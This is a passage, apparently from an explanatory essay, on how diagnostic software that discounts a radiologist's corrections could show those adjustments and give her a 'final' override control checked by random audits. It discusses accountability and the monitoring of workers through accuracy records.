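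The screen could show the model's 0.02, the radiologist's "present" and the 0.14 that the software used. She would then see that the software had discounted her answer, which she would otherwise not know, and she or a later reader could object. The display wouldn't correct anything by itself, and it would take time to read. It should appear only after she has answered, to avoid anchoring her.

It would also help to show the two predictions. In the toy arthritis model, with the narrowing at 0.9, a spur value of 0.14 gives severe arthritis a probability of 0.29 and a value of 1 gives it 0.85. That difference is large enough to justify asking a colleague for a second opinion. With the narrowing at 0.1, the probabilities are 0.04 and 0.33, so the diagnosis is "not severe" either way. Most of the changes people made in the experiments left the prediction the same, so requesting second opinions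 only for changes that alter it would take much less of colleagues' time. However, a small shift in probability can still matter if it affects treatment.

### The last word

If the disagreement persists despite these measures, whose value should stand depends on who has to answer for the result. If the radiologist signs the diagnosis, software that keeps 0.14 against her judgment makes her responsible for a value she rejected. Mou and colleagues write that experts "should remain able to override" a system that takes cases away from them. They also warn that records of people's accuracy could be used to monitor workers, and want those records used only for the deferral decision.

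Discounting a correction is easier to defend when the person making it is not responsible for the outcome, as with an anonymous volunteer who labels birds and might even be malicious. Someone else relies on the result, and no one has promised the volunteer that their corrections will be final.

Carey's separate shutdown code suggests a practical compromise for the radiologist. The software could weigh her answers by default and offer a control marked "final", which sets the concept to her value regardless of the model's probability or her record. The control has to ignore those numbers because it is meant to work when they are wrong. It would also accept every mistake she is sure of, and if she used it for every answer, the system would be back to a hard override. Auditing a random sample of her "final" answers would show how often they are right.
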